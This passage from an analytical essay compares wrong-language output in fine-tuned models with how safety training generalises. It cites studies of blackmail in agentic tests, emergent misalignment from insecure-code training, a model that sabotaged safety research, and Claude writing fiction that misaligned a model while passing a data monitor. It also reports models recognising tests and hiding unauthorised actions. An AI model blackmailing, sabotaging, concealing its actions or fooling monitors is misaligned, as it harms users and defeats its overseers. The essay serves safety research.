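About 10,000 examples of the model declining to do the wrong thing in nearly the same situation had little effect. Examples that also explained the choice worked much better. Training on chats in which the AI advised users worked just as well with about a 28th of the data, even though the user faced the dilemma and the AI had no tools. The quality of the replies was essential. Without a final rewrite by Claude to fit each reply to Anthropic's constitution, which states how Claude should behave, the rate was 19%.

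Training on similar scenarios didn't reduce misbehaviour in separate automated audits, which covered many other situations. The model trained on advice did best in those audits. Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed a similar pattern after Anthropic trained it on scenarios like the test. Its blackmail rate fell to nearly zero, but in situations far from that training it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which wasn't trained on this data. Similarly, the translation models' scores on trained directions were the same whether or not the models failed on new ones.

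### How good is the evidence for reversion?

Kutasov and colleagues support their explanation partly with an experiment in which Sonnet 4 misbehaved considerably more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. The safety training therefore seems to have tied good behaviour partly to the name, a little like how translation models learned to obey a language tag only when the input was English.

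The researchers also changed the prior directly by training a base model on invented stories about AIs that behave well, then giving it ordinary chat training. Misbehaviour fell, though the stories weren't about blackmail or anything like the test. The explanation predicts this, but a fix can work without revealing the cause. Adding Chinese examples largely stopped mT5 from writing German titles, even though the German had come from fine-tuning.

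Their argument against the other two causes also has a gap. They ran reinforcement learning on several versions of a smaller model, found that behaviour kept improving, and concluded that training wasn't the source of the problem. That run used only environments meant to teach harmlessness. It is good evidence that those environments were sound, but it can't rule out side effects from other training, such as training on difficult coding tasks. Measuring how often the base model continues the same scenarios with blackmail would be a more direct test, as it was for language.

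Alignment training often seems to have only narrow effects. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), written for Anthropic's interpretability team, says that such training often generalises poorly and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

But safety fixes can also carry over to new settings when someone selects for methods that do well on several tests at once. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents design training to correct ten known faults, including deception and flattery. The best methods also reduced the faults on a benchmark that the agents hadn't optimised for, in long simulated conversations, and in models up to 4.7 times as large. Anthropic notes that the researchers didn't check whether the gains would last through extensive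 further reinforcement learning on other tasks, which is the kind of training that turned Ukrainian reasoning into English.

### Changing what the model learns first

If gaps in fine-tuning let earlier tendencies through, developers could try to improve those tendencies. Kutasov and colleagues did this on a larger scale by training a base model on documents about Claude's constitution together with stories. The blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, and the advantage lasted through later reinforcement learning.

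The model learned the facts less well when the researchers turned the same documents into questions and answers. They suspect that a model treats documents as information about the world, whereas chats mostly teach it how the assistant talks.

In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) isolate the effect of training order more cleanly. Between pretraining and fine-tuning, they trained models on documents about a specification of the model's intended behaviour. Two models with identical fine-tuning then adopted different values in new situations, depending on which specification the documents had described. Gu and colleagues similarly found that a translation decoder that first learned what the language tags meant was less likely to ignore them later. In both cases the fine-tuning data fits more than one rule, and earlier training influences which one the model learns.

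Both safety experiments add documents after ordinary pretraining, which takes much less compute than repeating it. Putting good examples throughout the original pretraining data might work better or worse. The language results are a reason for some caution about relying on that alone. After pretraining, Llama 2 almost always continued Korean text in Korean, but fine-tuning still destroyed this behaviour.

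### When later training does the damage

*Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* studies how refusals can weaken even when the later training data is harmless. The cause could be the pull towards pretraining that elasticity predicts. The model could also be learning a new habit, because a dataset in which the assistant always helps fits "answer harmless requests" and "answer every request" equally well. English-only data is similarly ambiguous, because it fits both "answer English prompts in English" and "answer every prompt in English".

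Sometimes fine-tuning clearly creates the new tendency. Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o to write insecure code without telling the user, and the model then gave malicious answers to unrelated questions, which they called emergent misalignment. *Emergent Misalignment*, a talk by one of the researchers, describes the controls. Training on secure code produced no misalignment, and training on insecure code that the user had requested for a stated reason produced almost none. The misaligned model also still refused most harmful requests, so it hadn't simply lost its safety training.

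The most informative control used insecure code that the user had requested. The model learned to write insecure code in both versions, and only the situation differed. The model seems to have generalized something like an intention to harm the user, which only the unrequested code implied.

Wang, Dupre la Tour and colleagues found the same effect under other conditions, including reinforcement learning on reasoning models (*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, 2026). In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Owain Evans described a model that had learned to cheat on coding tasks during training at Anthropic. When researchers used it on a real codebase for safety research, it tried to sabotage the work.

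Of the three explanations, fine-tuning bias fits best, because the same base model fine-tuned on different data doesn't behave this way. Language habits spread too. Training on hard maths problems made a model use less Korean on general-knowledge questions. Pretraining still affects how far behaviour spreads. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard*, Soligo and colleagues (2026) found that a model can learn to misbehave only in the trained area if training penalises changes elsewhere. Without that penalty, the model learns general misbehaviour, which fits the data better than the narrow kind, withstands disturbance better and has more influence on the model's predictions of pretraining text. So pretraining may make some rules easier to learn than others, even when fine-tuning causes the behaviour.

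### Faulty examples that look harmless

Training data that teaches bad behaviour without anyone noticing is the safety counterpart of the translated prompts behind Claude Opus 4.6's Russian answers. Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (October 2026) showed in *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* that such data can exist. As a stress test, they had Claude write data that would misalign a small research model while passing a monitor similar to the ones Anthropic uses to screen its training data. Claude could practise against the monitor, and after enough attempts it succeeded, mostly with fiction and role-play.

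The game was deliberately one-sided, so it doesn't show how often harmful data slips through by accident. It does show that a model can turn out badly even when a screen has approved every training example. Fiction succeeded in this game, while Kutasov and colleagues used stories to improve behaviour, so stories seem able to move a model in either direction. A monitor that checks for bad instructions or bad advice may miss what makes a story harmful.

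The Claude language fault was easier to find in the data, in principle, because a language detector run on the English prompt and the Russian answer would have flagged the mismatch, even though each was acceptable on its own. No equally simple check exists for the character a model might learn from a short story.

### Where the comparison breaks down

The language of an answer is much easier to check than its harmfulness. Detectors make mistakes, but a person who reads the language can settle nearly any case in seconds. Whether an answer is harmful may depend on who is asking and what they could do with it. Aziz and colleagues used a language model to judge refusals, and it agreed with people on 92.5% of 600 examples, which is good for a task this simple. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* cites work across 28 languages in which model judges had difficulty with harm that depends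 on context, such as subtle bias. The multilingual testing exercise also concluded that people still need to check the model judge.

Safety failures can take a lot of work to produce. Any Korean prompt tests whether a model answers in Korean, but to look for blackmail and similar behaviour in mid-2026, Anthropic (2026) had to build simulations and run them on models from six developers.

Pretraining data also favours the right language more than it favours safe behaviour. Web text in Korean usually continues in Korean, so most base models already lean towards the right language. But questions on the web are rarely followed by polite refusals, and fiction contains many AIs that scheme. A return to the pretraining prior is therefore a more plausible explanation for safety failures than it was for wrong-language output. In terms of the log-odds example, fine-tuning has to push refusals up from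 a low starting point, so the bad behaviour comes back if the push weakens. The evidence that Llama's English answers came from fine-tuning is not a reason to expect that blackmail does too.

Users also give developers unprompted and fairly accurate reports of wrong-language output, but very few reports of some safety failures. Someone who asks a question in Korean and gets an answer in English knows at once that something is wrong. The person in Anthropic's example who gets overly kind feedback on a business plan may be delighted, and someone who wanted dangerous instructions has no reason to complain about receiving them.

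No model is known to hide its language errors, or to make fewer of them when it is being tested, but safety tests can't assume that a model will behave as it normally does. According to the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no misbehaviour in some of Anthropic's tests, but it had recognised that they were tests. It had also been trained on similar scenarios, which is a second reason to distrust its score. Lindsey reports that Claude and other AI systems have tried to cover up actions they weren't allowed to take, and that the newest models do more of their thinking without writing it down, which makes them harder to monitor.

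This last difference has exceptions. Training a model against a detector can produce outputs that merely satisfy the detector, even when the model has no intention to deceive. This happened with one of the mixed-language reasoning models.

### Is an easy case informative?

These differences mostly make safety harder to train than language, which is close to the best case for fine-tuning. The right language is usually obvious, correct examples are plentiful, outputs are very easy to check, and users complain about errors. Meta nevertheless released a version of Llama 3 that never passed the line check in Korean. If training fails to carry over under these conditions, it would be optimistic to assume that it carries over for behaviour that is rarer in pretraining and harder to check.

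The reply is partly persuasive, but Llama 3's successor scored 99.0% a few months later, so the original failure may reflect Meta's priorities more than a limit of fine-tuning. Wrong-language output shows that correct behaviour doesn't automatically spread to untrained conditions, and that developers can often fix the problem quickly once they measure it. Safety has no equally reliable measurement, so quick correction is the part of this pattern least likely to apply to safety behaviours.

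A more serious objection is that output language is a matter of format and has little to do with a model's goals. In Llama 3 8B, replacing a single token repaired about half of the failed responses. A change that small would be unlikely to remove a goal, because a system with a goal could find another way to reach it. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (evhub, 2025), Evan Hubinger considers most current models pretty well aligned and worries mainly about future ones. Wrong-language output in today's models provides little evidence about whether future ones will have dangerous goals.

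That objection seems right about goals, but it is weaker for the failures researchers have measured so far. A refusal that works in English but fails in Yoruba is a response to particular inputs, much like a choice of language, and Aziz and colleagues partly restored it by adjusting a threshold. Blackmail in a fictional scenario is an intermediate case, since it takes several steps of planning, yet changing the AI's name changed how often it occurred. Wrong-language output is useful for predicting how widely a trained response will apply, but it is a poor guide to what a capable system might plan.

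### Lessons for training and testing

Developers should keep some test conditions out of training. Gao and colleagues' scores on trained translation directions did not predict which prompt formats would fail on new ones. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, the separate audits found what the blackmail test had missed. Once developers train on cases like those in a test, it is no longer useful for this purpose and they need new ones. The test conditions should vary in language, length, tools, and the AI's name and role.

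Varied training data helps most when it breaks a shortcut. In the Command R experiment, a small share of other languages was enough to make "answer in English" a bad rule. Kutasov and colleagues added tool definitions and longer instructions to chats that didn't need them, and the model improved faster on the agent scenarios, presumably because it could no longer associate good behaviour with the absence of tools. Variety that doesn't target a shortcut is less dependable, and random prompt formats made one of Gao and colleagues' models worse. A developer needs to find the feature that all the current examples share and vary it.

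It also helps to penalise the unwanted output directly. A short training stage with such a penalty nearly eliminated off-target output in one of Zan and colleagues' translation experiments. Krasnodębska and colleagues' refusal training also penalised harmful answers, but all their versions did, so the experiment can't show how much the penalty contributed. With a penalty, though, the model may learn to avoid too much. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026), which builds safety training data for 60 languages, points out that a model that blocks harm by refusing harmless requests isn't fully aligned. A model that refuses everything would get a perfect score on a test that counts only harmful answers, so Aziz and colleagues reported refusal rates for both harmful and harmless requests.

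Auditors should check how prompts and responses are paired, as well as checking each one separately. Wang, Jiao and colleagues sharply reduced off-target translation by removing mismatched pairs, and in the Claude Opus 4.6 case only the pairing was wrong. The stress test by Balcells Obeso and colleagues suggests that even a good audit will miss some harmful data, so developers also need to test the trained model.

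Developers should find out where the behaviour came from before choosing a repair, because the right repair depends on the source. Llama 2's English answers did not come from its English-dominated pretraining, though that was the obvious explanation. Developers can investigate safety behaviours with the same comparisons, between the base model and the fine-tuned one, and between training with and without the suspect examples. If the behaviour comes from pretraining, training on documents and stories before fine-tuning may help. If it comes from gaps in the fine-tuning data, developers need to fill them. If it comes from faulty examples, adding more good data could leave the fault in place.
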